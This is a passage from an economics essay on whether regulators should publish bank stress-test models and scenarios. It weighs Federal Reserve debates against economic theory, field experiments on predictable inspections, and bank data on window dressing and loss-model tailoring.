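A bank's result limits what it may pay its shareholders, and without the full models the bank cannot check the calculation. If the invented bank believed its buffer should be 3 percent rather than 3.5, a difference worth $2 billion, it could not tell whether the Fed had made a mistake or seen a risk the bank had missed. Government agencies normally explain binding decisions and let the people affected contest them. This due process argument holds even if the models are excellent.

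The second argument is that publication exposes errors. In a joint statement that Bao quotes, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association credited transparency and public participation with improving the framework, which they said should be more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Banks know their own loans well, and economists with no stake in the result can also examine a published model.

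Banks have the most data, the most money at stake and good reason to be selective about what they object to. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted a "one-way ratchet" in which banks would object wherever the models overstated their losses and keep quiet wherever the models understated them. The milder commodity shocks in the final 2026 scenarios fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it, since the Fed said it wanted to make the shocks more plausible and the scenarios remained about as severe overall.

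Volatility in the results is a weaker reason to publish. Banks had good reason to complain about it, since their combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and 1.8 in the 2025 test. But averaging the results removes most of that volatility, and the Fed could have done so without disclosing any equations. Publication adds some protection against swings caused by model changes, because banks can see material changes in advance and argue against them.

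### Barr's case against

Barr expects banks to use the published models in three ways. They could move into risky assets whose losses the models underestimate, engage in window dressing, or buy short-lived hedges that reduce losses in the test but that no one could realistically maintain during a crisis.

A more predictable test could also shrink the management buffer. If the invented bank holds one percentage point of its excess capital in case next year's test brings an unpleasant surprise, it could pay out $4 billion once that risk has gone. The bank would then be weaker in any crisis. Large banks paid out record sums to shareholders after the 2026 test, according to Bao. This is consistent with Barr's argument, but it is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure because all the banks had passed and their buffers were frozen.

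Barr also worries that banks will invest less in finding risks for themselves. They would manage their risks to fit the Fed's models and the limited range of conditions in its scenarios. This could lead to the model monoculture and portfolio convergence that the Fed warned of in 2019. The Fed's models may also become outdated, because every material change must now go through public comment while banks keep inventing new products.

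Barr said the credit, market and operational risk models proposed in the October package would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion across the industry. That increase would have come from softer models, which the Fed could have adopted without publishing them. The figure also excludes the proposed revenue model, which the Fed expected to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates and so reward optimistic ones. The board maintains that the final rules will not materially change overall capital requirements.

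Nobody has produced a comparable figure for gaming. Barr complained that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital it would cost. The mechanisms are plausible, and researchers have measured some of them in earlier tests, but neither side has shown whether their effects are large enough to outweigh the benefits of outside scrutiny. Barr thought this uncertainty was a reason to wait, since the Fed cannot take back a published model. He seems right on this point, because a board that waited could still publish later.

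His own remedy was to cut the link between the test and the capital requirement. In a speech quoted in American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*, he suggested raising ordinary capital requirements to make up for the lost buffer and keeping the test as a tool for supervisors. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the pressure group Better Markets, took a similar view of the final rules. Cutting the link would give a bank much less to gain from a good result, but it would also make the bank's capital requirement less responsive to its particular risks.

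### Cook's objection about timing

Lisa Cook, another governor, supported the freeze and the 2026 scenarios but saw a problem with the timing. The Fed used to release its scenarios in February, when the banks' 31 December balance sheets were already final. To allow public comment, it released the 2026 scenarios on 24 October 2025 but kept the jump-off date of 31 December. The banks therefore had 68 days to rearrange their balance sheets, 30 of them after the comment period had closed. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026) gave the example of a bank reshuffling its securities to reduce its projected losses. She compared the comment period to an exam preview that also gave banks "a window to change their answers to score better".

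Cook thought that freezing the buffers reduced the problem for 2026, because a better result would not lower any bank's requirement. But the board did not vote for the freeze until 4 February, five weeks after the jump-off date. A bank deciding in November whether to reshuffle its securities did not yet know whether the result would affect its requirement. Window dressing may therefore have contributed to the small fall in capital in 2026, though the model changes, a scenario that Barr put at the mild end of past tests, and real improvements at the banks could each explain it too.

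The remedy in the October 2025 proposal was the earlier jump-off date. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) set out the full calendar.

| Event | 2026 test | Calendar proposed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump-off date | 31 December 2025 | 30 September |
| Fed publishes proposed scenarios | 24 October 2025 | By 15 October |
| Fed publishes final scenarios | 4 February 2026 | By 15 February |
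| Time for banks to adjust to the scenarios | 68 days | None, if the Fed publishes after 30 September |

The bank associations asked the Fed to keep the 31 December date. They argued that an earlier date would make the projections more volatile and cause serious operational difficulties. Those complaints may be fair, but an October release and a December date would leave Cook's window between the two open every year. The Fed could also close the window by keeping the December date and releasing the scenarios in January, as the European Banking Authority did for its 2025 test, though that would leave little time for comment before the test.

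Bao writes that the final rules change the test calendar but does not give the new jump-off date. It is probably 30 September, since the rules largely follow the proposals. Cook must have voted for the rules, because the board has seven members and Barr cast the only vote against.

Banks can still predict the scenario even if an earlier date stops them from reacting to its exact details. Under the Fed's long-standing guide, unemployment in the severe scenario rises by three to five percentage points, or to 10 percent if that is higher. When actual unemployment is below 5 percent, 10 percent is the obvious guess, and the Fed chose it for 2026 and the four previous tests. Every new guide makes another variable easier to forecast. The second market shock adds some uncertainty, but only for banks with large trading books.

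A bank that has the models may not need the scenario. If the models project small losses on an asset in one severe recession, they will probably do so in most others. In Sullivan & Cromwell's calendar, the Fed publishes its models by 15 May, 138 days before 30 September. Unless the Fed then makes large changes, a bank would have the whole summer to work out which assets to avoid holding on that date.

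The new calendar could also lead banks to shift some of their effort from window dressing to lobbying. During the comment period, each bank would know both the balance sheet it would be tested on and the Fed's proposed scenario. It could calculate which variables hurt it most and argue that their proposed values were implausible. The Fed can discount such arguments, and publishing them lets outsiders see who asked for which changes.

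The choice of date makes no difference to lasting changes in a bank's business. If a bank has permanently shifted its lending towards loans on which the models project small losses, its portfolio will be the same on 30 September as on 31 December. If those loans are safer, the test has done some good. If the models are wrong about them, the bank will have taken on more risk while its required capital fell, and other banks that have seen the same models may have done the same.

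## Economic models and field experiments on announcing a test

Barr and the banks disagree about what a firm does once it knows how the authority will test it. Economists have studied the same question in schools, on roads and in markets. Some have modelled when announcing a test improves behaviour and when it distorts it. Others have run field experiments in which an authority made only some inspections predictable, though none of these experiments involved a rare disaster.

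### Paying for measured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants an employee to do several things but can measure only some of them. They opened with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the test instead.

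In the model, how burdensome the teacher finds her work depends only on the total attention she gives it, so an hour on fractions is as burdensome as an hour on essays. If the school pays a bonus for fractions alone, she may work more, but she also has a reason to move every hour to fractions. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should reward a task less strongly when the other tasks competing for the same attention are harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

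A fixed wage makes sense only if the teacher would do a fair amount of work without a bonus. Similarly, the narrow test hurt the firm with six hazards only if the firm would have prepared broadly without the test. Barr's proposal to cut the link between the stress test and the capital requirement is close to a fixed wage, and it too relies on banks and their supervisors to keep looking for risks when the results don't affect the capital requirement.

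Holmstrom and Milgrom also mentioned a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to questions on the state's tests. This was gaming the test, which is different from narrowing what is taught, as a teacher does when she drops essays to drill fractions.

One of their remedies is for the employer to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and to offer strong incentives only in the first. An insurer could have one team estimate losses in the prescribed scenarios while another, with its own budget and no stake in the result, looks for disasters that nobody has listed. This would protect the second team's time, but the board could still cut that team's budget to improve the test result.

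### Ten topics, two checks

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that keeping a test secret to stop teachers from teaching to it can backfire. He compared an exam to the policing of speeding. If police with only a few patrol cars announce which stretches of road they will watch, drivers slow down on those stretches. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, but they may also decide that the risk of being caught is too small to matter.

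In a simplified case, a course has ten topics, and learning each one takes a student 1 unit of effort. The examiner will check two topics and penalize the student for each of those two that the student has not learned.

If the examiner announces the two topics, the student ignores the other eight and learns those two as long as the penalty is at least 1. If the examiner keeps the choice secret, each topic has a 0.2 chance of appearing, so the student compares 0.2 times the penalty with the cost of 1.

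| Penalty per failed topic | Topics learned if announced | Expected penalty per topic if secret | Topics learned if secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 10 |

If the topics are kept secret, a student learns all ten when the penalty is above 5 and none when it is below 5. A student who learns nothing faces an expected total of twice the penalty under either rule. Announcing the topics concentrates that total on two of them, while secrecy spreads it over ten. Secrecy therefore works better only when the expected penalty on each topic exceeds the effort of preparing for it.

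Some students find the material harder than others. Suppose a slower student needs 2 units of effort to learn each topic and the penalty is 8. If the examiner keeps the topics secret, her expected penalty is 1.6 per topic, which is less than the effort of learning it, so she learns nothing. She would learn both tested topics if the examiner named them. Lazear concluded that the examiner should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning hard. A small insurer with two risk analysts may be in the same position as the slower student.

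The examiner can also name more topics than she will check. With a penalty of 3, a student whose cost is 1 per topic will learn a list of up to six, because even with six, each topic has a one-in-three chance of being checked and so an expected penalty of 1. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, applied similar reasoning to the police and showed that random bursts of especially heavy surveillance can be part of the strategy that minimises crime. Concentrating the police deters people at least some of the time, when spreading them thinly might deter nobody.

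So far the student cares only about the exam. If knowing each topic is also worth 0.5 to her in later life, the break-even penalty under secrecy falls from 5 to 2.5, since 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 1. A penalty of 3 would then make her learn all ten. Most firms also have their own reason to prepare, because a disaster would cost them money whether or not a regulator had tested them for it. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and other people bear the rest of the damage, so a firm's own interest in preparing is usually weaker than society's.

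### How secrecy can make a bank too cautious

In the ten-topic example, learning is always good. A bank's choices are harder to judge, because some risky loans are worth making and others aren't. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, modeled a bank that knows more about its assets than the regulator but wants to take more risk than is good for society.

They gave an example in which a safe asset always pays $1. A risky one pays $2 in normal times and a smaller amount *ω*, between 0 and 1, in a crisis. A crisis has probability *p*, and it costs society an extra amount *L* if the bank holds the risky asset. The gains from choosing the risky asset over the safe one are

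bank's gain = 2(1 − *p*) + *pω* − 1

society's gain = bank's gain − *pL*

If a crisis has a probability of 10 percent and *L* is $8.50, the bank gains between 80 and 90 cents whatever *ω* is. Society gains only if *ω* is above 0.5. The bank knows *ω*, but the regulator has only a model's estimate of it and passes the bank if the estimate is above a threshold. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

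If the regulator discloses its model, the bank can work out whether the risky asset will pass. If it will, the bank buys it, even when it knows the model is too optimistic. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University summary for general readers, Leitner and Williams compared this to giving the bank a "green light". If the model is secret, the bank has to guess what it will predict, and a bank that knows its asset is bad will avoid it because it expects to fail. But a bank with a good asset may also avoid it, because the model might wrongly fail it.

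In this invented example, a cautious bank and a reckless bank can each buy one good asset and one bad one. A bank earns $100 million from each asset that passes the test. Each asset that fails costs the cautious bank $900 million and the reckless bank $100 million. The cautious bank therefore buys an asset only if it has at least a 90 percent chance of passing, while the reckless bank needs only 50 percent. Society gains $100 million for each good asset a bank holds and loses $100 million for each bad one. In a hard test, the good asset passes 80 percent of the time and the bad one 10 percent. In an easy test, the figures are 95 and 60 percent.

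| The two banks | Secret, hard test | Secret, easy test | Disclosed, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | $0 | $190m | $140m |
| Both reckless | $160m | $70m | $140m |
| One of each | $80m | $130m | $140m |

If both banks are cautious, a hard secret test deters them from buying the good asset, but the regulator can solve this by making the test easier. If both are reckless, the regulator should keep the test hard. In both cases, society's expected gain is higher with secrecy than with disclosure. If one bank is cautious and the other reckless, disclosure gives the higher expected gain, because an easy secret test lets the reckless bank buy the bad asset and a hard one deters the cautious bank from buying the good asset.

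Leitner and Williams proved general versions of these results. If the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure. If it must apply one pass mark to banks that differ enough, full disclosure is better. The choice therefore depends partly on how much banks differ, and neither Barr nor the banks' associations have offered an estimate of that.

The regulator can also disclose part of what it knows, for example by promising to tell a bank only whether the model's estimate for an asset is above or below a certain level. A bank told "below" will probably avoid the asset, but the drawback is that a bank told "above" may take too much risk. In the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) concluded that some disclosure may be best when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very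 costly. In the 2020 version, they paired partial disclosure with a hard test for banks that don't much mind failing, and full secrecy with an easy test for banks that mind a great deal.

Some policymakers had argued that if the Federal Reserve published its models, it would have to raise capital requirements to make up for banks gaming the tests. In the paper's economic model, this is only sometimes true. A regulator that relies on secrecy to restrain a reckless bank may need a very high pass mark, which it can lower once it discloses its models.

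These results apply only partly to prescribed scenarios, for two reasons. First, Leitner and Williams studied the disclosure of models, and a bank that knows the scenario but not the model still can't fully predict its result. Second, they assumed that a bank either passes or fails. The Federal Reserve's test now leads to a larger or smaller buffer, so a bank that slightly misjudges the model faces only a slightly larger buffer than it expected. That should weaken the fear that makes secrecy harmful.

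### When investors reward one kind of safety

Since 2019 the Federal Reserve has shown how its models treat some hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warned that banks might crowd into similar portfolios and neglect loans whose test results were less certain. This portfolio convergence could happen even if the models were right on average.

Dogra and Rhee (2017) reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism in *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*. In their model, the pressure on banks comes from investors, who use the test results to decide which banks to lend to. There are two kinds of crisis, and the regulator understands only one of them. Banks whose assets pay off in that crisis pass the test. Banks whose assets pay off in the other crisis are sound, and the system needs them, but the regulator can't tell them apart from banks with bad assets.

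Suppose that of 100 banks, 80 are sound and pass the test, 10 are sound in a way the test can't detect, and 10 are bad. The last 20 fail. Without published results, an investor who picks a bank at random has a 90 percent chance of finding a sound one. Once the results are published, investors know that a bank that failed has only a 50 percent chance of being sound, and they will either charge it much more or refuse to lend. A bank that foresees this will choose assets that help it pass. Each bank then looks safer, but if the crisis that wasn't tested comes, few banks will hold anything that does well in it.

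Dogra and Rhee concluded that a regulator should commit in advance to publish only when bad banks are very few or very many. With one bad bank instead of ten, 10 of the 11 that fail are sound, so failing carries little stigma. With 200 bad banks, fewer than a third of all banks are sound, and investors might refuse to lend to any bank unless the results identified the 80 that pass. Between these extremes, publication does more to discourage diversification than to restore confidence. But once the banks have chosen their assets, publishing never does harm in the model and often helps, so a regulator will be tempted to break its promise.

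They also found a use for a less precise test. If some bad banks pass, the banks that fail are better on average, so a sound but unusual bank suffers less from failing. Supervisors would find this recommendation uncomfortable because they would have to pass banks that a more precise test would fail. The paper is a preliminary draft about publishing results, and it does not measure how much real tests have reduced diversification.

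### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

Between 2010 and 2011, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan let researchers randomise how they ran a campaign against drink-driving. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 40 police stations and a main trial with 183, in an area of about 30 million people. Drivers there had almost never been breathalysed. In the areas without a campaign, surveyors watched on 925 nights and saw police running a checkpoint seven times.

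Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week where possible. Others moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days. A control group held none. The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week, always from seven to ten in the evening.

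Night accidents fell by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent across all the stations with checkpoints, during the campaign and the 90 days after it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute these reductions to rotating checkpoints in the abstract, but the results show that both figures are averages that include fixed checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints alone reduced accidents by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent. The effects of fixed checkpoints were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two types was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were rarer.

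The arrests suggest that drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. When the police always used the same place, they caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they went there, which did not happen when they rotated among three places. Rotating checkpoints also caught about 10 percent more drunk drivers per night, although two of the three places were expected to be worse for catching them. That difference could be chance, but if drivers had not been avoiding the fixed checkpoints, we would expect those to have caught more.

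After the campaign, the police held one last check at each station's second-best place, and the result fits less neatly. Only 109 stations carried out this check. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked there before, so any drivers who had changed route should have turned up. Instead the police caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers than in the control group, an effect that lasted about 39 days. Some drivers who met the police on one road apparently concluded that the other was risky too. Fixed checks therefore gave some protection in places where the police had not been checking, although not enough to produce a clear fall in accidents.

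Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to compare other campaigns. For drivers who had never seen a crackdown, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were on every road. For drivers who already had accurate beliefs about the police, the best campaign lasted only 20 days and put 90 percent of the checkpoints on the favourite road. Concentrated enforcement can therefore work better than rotation, depending on what people expect.

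The trial can't show how much of rotation's advantage came from surprise. Rotating stations covered three roads and fixed ones covered one, so drivers in the rotating areas had fewer safe routes as well as less idea of where the police would be. Publishing a timetable of visits to all three roads would have separated the two effects, but the police did not try this.

### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fish service let researchers schedule its inspections of street markets in the five central regions, excluding Santiago. Fish vendors in these markets travel in circuits, selling in different neighbourhoods on different days of the week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, assigned 39 of the 106 circuits to inspections on a predictable schedule and 44 to inspections on changing days.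 The other 23 had no inspections. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers also sent 29 mystery shoppers to ask for hake, without telling the vendors or the inspectors. Hake became harder to buy everywhere that month. The share of stalls selling it fell by 6.0 percentage points more in circuits with predictable inspections than in the control group, a difference that could easily have been chance. In circuits with unpredictable inspections, it fell by 19.2 points more than in the control group. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

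The shoppers found out how vendors were escaping the fines. Some kept the hake in a cooler at the back of the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban, because inspectors tended to let frozen fish pass. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of September, nearly 70 percent of the stalls that still sold hake in the inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it. In control circuits far from any inspections, the shoppers saw neither trick after the inspections began.

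The researchers could measure this gaming directly. In circuits with inspections and no public information campaign, visible fresh hake fell by 17.8 points relative to the control group, while all hake, including hidden and frozen fish, fell by 13.0. The second figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect. An inspector who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated how well the inspections worked.

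Vendors also moved their sales. The same vendor sold more hake on days and in markets that inspectors had not visited, and sometimes closed the stall in the market that they had visited. The fish service chose which markets to visit, partly for convenience, so comparing visited and unvisited markets gives weaker evidence than comparing schedules. The shift in sales still helps explain why a predictable schedule achieved so little.

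More frequent inspections did not help either. One visit a week cut sales by 16.2 points and two cut them by 7.0, though that difference could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggested that vendors learned from each visit how inspectors worked, for example that they rarely opened the coolers. If so, a supervisor who repeats a test more often may also teach firms how to pass it.

As in Lazear's model, surprise inspections work only if the threat behind them is strong enough. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency that can make many visits should spread them unpredictably, but one with few inspectors does better in the long run by concentrating on a single market. Surprise visits also cost the fish service more because it had to keep inspectors on call. Even so, J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* ranks infrequent, unpredictable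 visits as the most cost-effective strategy in the trial, and the fish service later made its inspections less predictable.

### Hospital inspections in Denmark

Accreditation inspectors usually tell hospitals months ahead when they will visit. Critics argue that hospitals then make themselves look better than usual for the inspection. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that tested this in 2014 and 2015 with 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals.

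Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. They judged each department they visited against 113 indicators, such as whether staff followed the rules on patient safety, which gave 16,202 measurements.

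The surprise made no detectable difference. Both groups met the standards about 96 percent of the time, with the surprise-inspection hospitals 0.6 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, P = 0.54). The researchers had expected failures to double from 5 to 10 percent. The result rules out an effect that large, but not a smaller one. Because failures were so rare, a difference of 2.5 points would still mean surprise inspections found over 50 percent more problems.

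The hospitals also had little reason to prepare for an announced inspection, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation. Many Danish doctors already regarded accreditation as a waste of time, and managers may have decided to do nothing. If so, the inspectors saw ordinary conditions in both groups. In the ten-topic example, if the penalty is zero, the student learns nothing under either rule, and an examiner who compared the two would wrongly conclude that announcements do no harm.

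The null result is still useful because many stress tests also have weak consequences, and a supervisor might lose little by announcing such a test. Hospitals elsewhere may behave differently, since Ehlers and colleagues cite a pilot study in two Australian accreditation programmes suggesting that more organisations would fail if given short notice.

### From inspections to rare disasters

All three trials hid when or where an inspection would take place, but not what the inspectors would look for. Drivers knew that drink-driving was illegal, vendors knew about the hake ban, and hospitals knew the standards. A driver could pass any checkpoint by staying sober, but a firm that doesn't know which disaster the authority will choose has no equally simple way to comply. Evidence that surprise checkpoints work on drivers is therefore not direct evidence that secret scenarios would work for firms.

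The ten-topic example also assumed a syllabus, a short list of topics that could be tested. If there are a thousand possible disasters and the authority secretly tests two, each has a 0.002 chance of being tested. Preparing for any one of them, at 1 unit of effort, is worthwhile only if the penalty for being unprepared is at least 500. But some preparation works for many disasters. Suppose the student can learn a general method, good enough for any topic, with 4 units of effort, and the penalty is 3 for each tested topic she isn't prepared for. If the two topics are announced, she learns only those, which takes 2 units. If they are secret, her expected penalty for doing nothing is 6, so she learns the method. This holds whether there are ten topics or a thousand.

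Keeping scenarios secret should therefore shift firms towards preparation that is useful across different disasters, such as spare capital or a crisis team with the authority to act, while announcing them should lead firms to prepare more for the named disasters. An authority that wants both kinds of preparation would need to announce some disasters and keep others secret, perhaps by drawing them from an undisclosed pool. No field experiment has yet tested this prediction on firms.

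Firms also learn about a test differently from the drivers and fish vendors, who had to discover the pattern by running into the police or the inspectors. In Rajasthan, that took long enough for even the fixed checkpoints to have some effect on the next road. Lloyd's and the Federal Reserve publish their scenarios, so firms can start responding at once. But the drivers and vendors in these trials wanted to break a rule, while most firms want to survive a disaster for their own reasons, so they may keep up some of the preparation that the test doesn't cover.

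The effect of announcing a test also depends on how long it takes to prepare. A driver can decide to stay sober an hour before setting out, and a vendor can clear the hake off the stall when an inspector comes into view, but an insurer can't train a crisis team on the morning of an exercise. A supervisor who tests without warning therefore learns more about preparation that takes months than about anything a firm can change in a day, but the firm gets no chance to fix a weakness before the test. If a surprise test is meant to get firms to improve, the supervisor has to let them act on the results afterwards.

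The researchers in Rajasthan could count accidents on every road, and the shoppers in Chile could ask for fish that the inspectors never saw, so both could check what happened outside the inspections. Supervisors of rare disasters can't make that check, because nobody can count a bank's losses in a depression that hasn't happened. Evidence on whether stress tests narrow preparation therefore has to come mostly from what firms do in ordinary years, such as which loans they make and which assets they hold around the jump-off date.

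## What bank data show about responses to stress tests

Supervisors keep monthly or quarterly records of what banks own and whom they lend to. Economists have used these records to see what banks change when a test approaches, usually by comparing tested banks with untested ones. If the average CET1 ratio of tested banks rises from 14.0 to 14.6 percent while that of similar untested banks rises from 15.0 to 15.4 percent, the estimated effect of the test is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points.

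This method, called difference in differences, lets the two groups start from different levels. But it assumes that without the test their ratios would have moved in parallel. This is a strong assumption, because authorities test the largest banks and leave out the small ones.

### Selling risk before the reference date

On 23 October 2013, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would examine the assets of 130 large banks before becoming their supervisor. It would value what they held on 31 December and then use those values in a stress test. The banks had 69 days to rearrange their balance sheets, one day more than in the American case that troubled Cook.

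Twenty-five of the banks the ECB reviewed were German. In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2020) compared reviewed German banks with German banks that the ECB did not review. The German central bank's registers list each bank's bonds monthly and its larger loans quarterly, so the researchers could see whether the two groups treated the same bond or borrower differently.

By the end of December, the reviewed banks had increased their holdings of top-rated securities by about 4 percent relative to the others. They had cut their holdings of the riskiest bonds, those with long maturities and low ratings, by 26 percent, but the riskiest loans by only 3 percent. A bank can sell a bond in minutes, but a loan to a local manufacturer has no ready buyer. Investment funds bought the risky bonds, especially funds that already held securities issued by the reviewed banks.

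When the ECB finished its review in July 2014, the reviewed banks went back to their earlier level of risky bonds, so their reduction had been window dressing. They did not restore their riskier loans. The firms that lost this credit could not replace it elsewhere, and they had lower sales, investment and employment for more than a year. In a 2023 version of the paper, Abbassi and colleagues add that even highly productive firms suffered if they were among the riskier borrowers.

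Banks often tidy their accounts at the end of a year, whether or not a test is coming. Abbassi and colleagues therefore looked at December 2012 and December 2014, when no review was pending, and found no such effect. They found it again in December 2015, ahead of the 2016 stress test. The results also held when they compared only banks close to the ECB review's €30 billion size threshold, which is a good answer to the objection that large and small banks differ. The main limitation is that the ECB had not yet given the banks a scenario. The banks were hiding risk in general, so the data can't show how they would have responded to a particular disaster.

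### Raising the capital ratio for one day

Later EU tests followed a timetable that banks knew well. For the 2021 and 2023 tests, the European Banking Authority published its method the previous November, used 31 December as the starting date and released the scenario at the end of January. In *Gaming the Test?*, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) used confidential supervisory data on 79 banks in the 2021 test and 95 in the 2023 test. They matched each bank with a smaller one that did not take part.

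In the last quarter before the test, the tested banks' CET1 ratios rose by 0.2 percentage points relative to the matched banks. The 25% of banks that went on to lose the most capital in the scenario raised their ratios by about 2 percentage points, starting two quarters before the test. The 25% that lost the least showed no clear change.

Sorting banks by a later result can mislead, so Barbieri and colleagues also sorted them by their result in the previous test. Banks that had done badly in that test also raised their ratios by up to 2 points. They had good reason to expect another bad result, since half of the worst scorers in 2021 were among the worst again in 2023.

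The increase faded while the test was still running. Suppose a bank normally has a ratio of 13 percent, raises it to 15 percent for 31 December, and loses 6 points in the scenario. It reports a low point of 9 percent instead of the roughly 7 percent it would have reached with its usual balance sheet. Barbieri and colleagues scored banks by the size of the fall, which is 6 points in both cases, and this may help explain why these banks scored badly despite their efforts.

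The 2-point estimate is probably too high. The worst scorers kept their capital roughly steady and cut their risk-weighted assets by about 5 percent. At the tested banks' average ratio of 18 percent, that cut would raise the ratio by just under 1 point, and a 2-point rise would require a 10 percent cut. The two figures are separate estimates with their own margins of error, so they need not agree exactly, but the gap is wide enough to justify some caution about the 2-point estimate.

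The comparison group is also weaker than in the German study. Even after matching, the typical tested bank was about twenty times as large as its untested partner. Barbieri and colleagues allowed for differences in size, profitability and country, and they report that the effect went beyond ordinary year-end adjustments. They also tested whether the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand, and the result passed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.08 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

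Barbieri and colleagues also found that the liquidity coverage ratio, which the test hardly measures, fell by about 30 percent at the tested banks as the test approached. This ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the withdrawals it should expect in a 30-day crisis. The researchers think that banks moved resources to improve their capital ratios, since the test is mainly about solvency. If so, this is an example of narrowing, because the banks weakened their preparation for a run to look better prepared for a recession.

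That is the closest thing to narrowing in these studies. But the average tested bank began with a liquidity ratio above 200 percent, so a 30 percent fall would leave it at around 150 percent, still well above the legal minimum of 100 percent.

In both of these European episodes, banks did not need to see the scenario in advance. A bank can window-dress if it knows the date and roughly what the examiner dislikes. An earlier jump-off date in the United States would therefore probably not end window dressing. Barbieri and colleagues cite Cornett and colleagues (2020), who found similar behaviour before the Federal Reserve's tests, when the Fed still released its scenarios after the jump-off date.

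### Fitting the model to the scenario

Once the European Banking Authority has published its scenario, a bank can no longer change the balance sheet it will be tested on, but it can still change its loss model. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) looked for signs of such model changes at 50 banks in the EU tests of 2014 and 2016.

The banks keep their models private, but the authority publishes the loan losses they project for each country and year. Niepmann and Stebunovs, two economists at the Federal Reserve, worked backwards from these projections to an approximate model for each bank:

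log(*l* / (1 − *l*)) = *α* + *β* × *F*

Here *l* is the share of loans lost, and *F* measures how bad the economy gets in a country, based on its growth, unemployment and inflation. The number *α* is the bank's general level of losses, and *β* is how strongly its losses respond to the economy. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated these numbers separately for each year, and for companies and households.

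They then ran each year's models on the other year's scenario and loans. The table gives the total losses of all 50 banks in the adverse scenario.

| Models used | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

In each column, the models from the same year as the scenario give the smaller loss. If the banks had kept their 2014 models for the 2016 test, their projected losses would have been €58 billion higher, or about a third. On the 2014 scenario, the 2016 models gave losses more than €130 billion larger than the 2014 models did. A general turn towards optimism or a shift to safer customers can't explain this pattern, because either would have made the 2016 models give smaller losses on both scenarios.

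The same pattern appeared at individual banks. Banks that would have lost much more in the 2016 scenario than in the 2014 one under their old models made the model changes that reduced losses the most. This held even after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in how risky the banks' loans were. The changes also reduced losses more at banks that already used their own models to set everyday capital requirements. Such models are more complicated and so easier to adjust.

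Some of this could be a side effect of the method. A model estimated on one year's data fits that year and makes errors in any other, and with this kind of equation the errors don't cancel out. If a true loss rate of 1 percent is equally likely to come out doubled or halved, the average estimate is 1.25 percent. Swapping models would therefore tend to raise estimated losses even if no bank had tailored anything.

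Investors' reaction is harder to explain as an estimation error. When the authority released the 2016 results, share prices and the cost of insuring against default both rose more at banks whose projected losses had fallen because of model changes. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends, and did not believe the loans had become safer.

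For most banks the gain was modest. With the old models, losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by an average of 1.7 percent of a bank's CET1 capital. For the invented American bank with $48 billion of capital, that would be about $0.8 billion, or 0.2 percentage points of its CET1 ratio. The ten banks that gained most averaged 15 percent, which would be 1.8 percentage points for the invented bank. In another version of the paper, Niepmann and Stebunovs put the overall average at 2.8 percent and the average for the twenty banks that gained most at 12 percent. The average gain is positive in both versions, but its size depends on how they estimated it.

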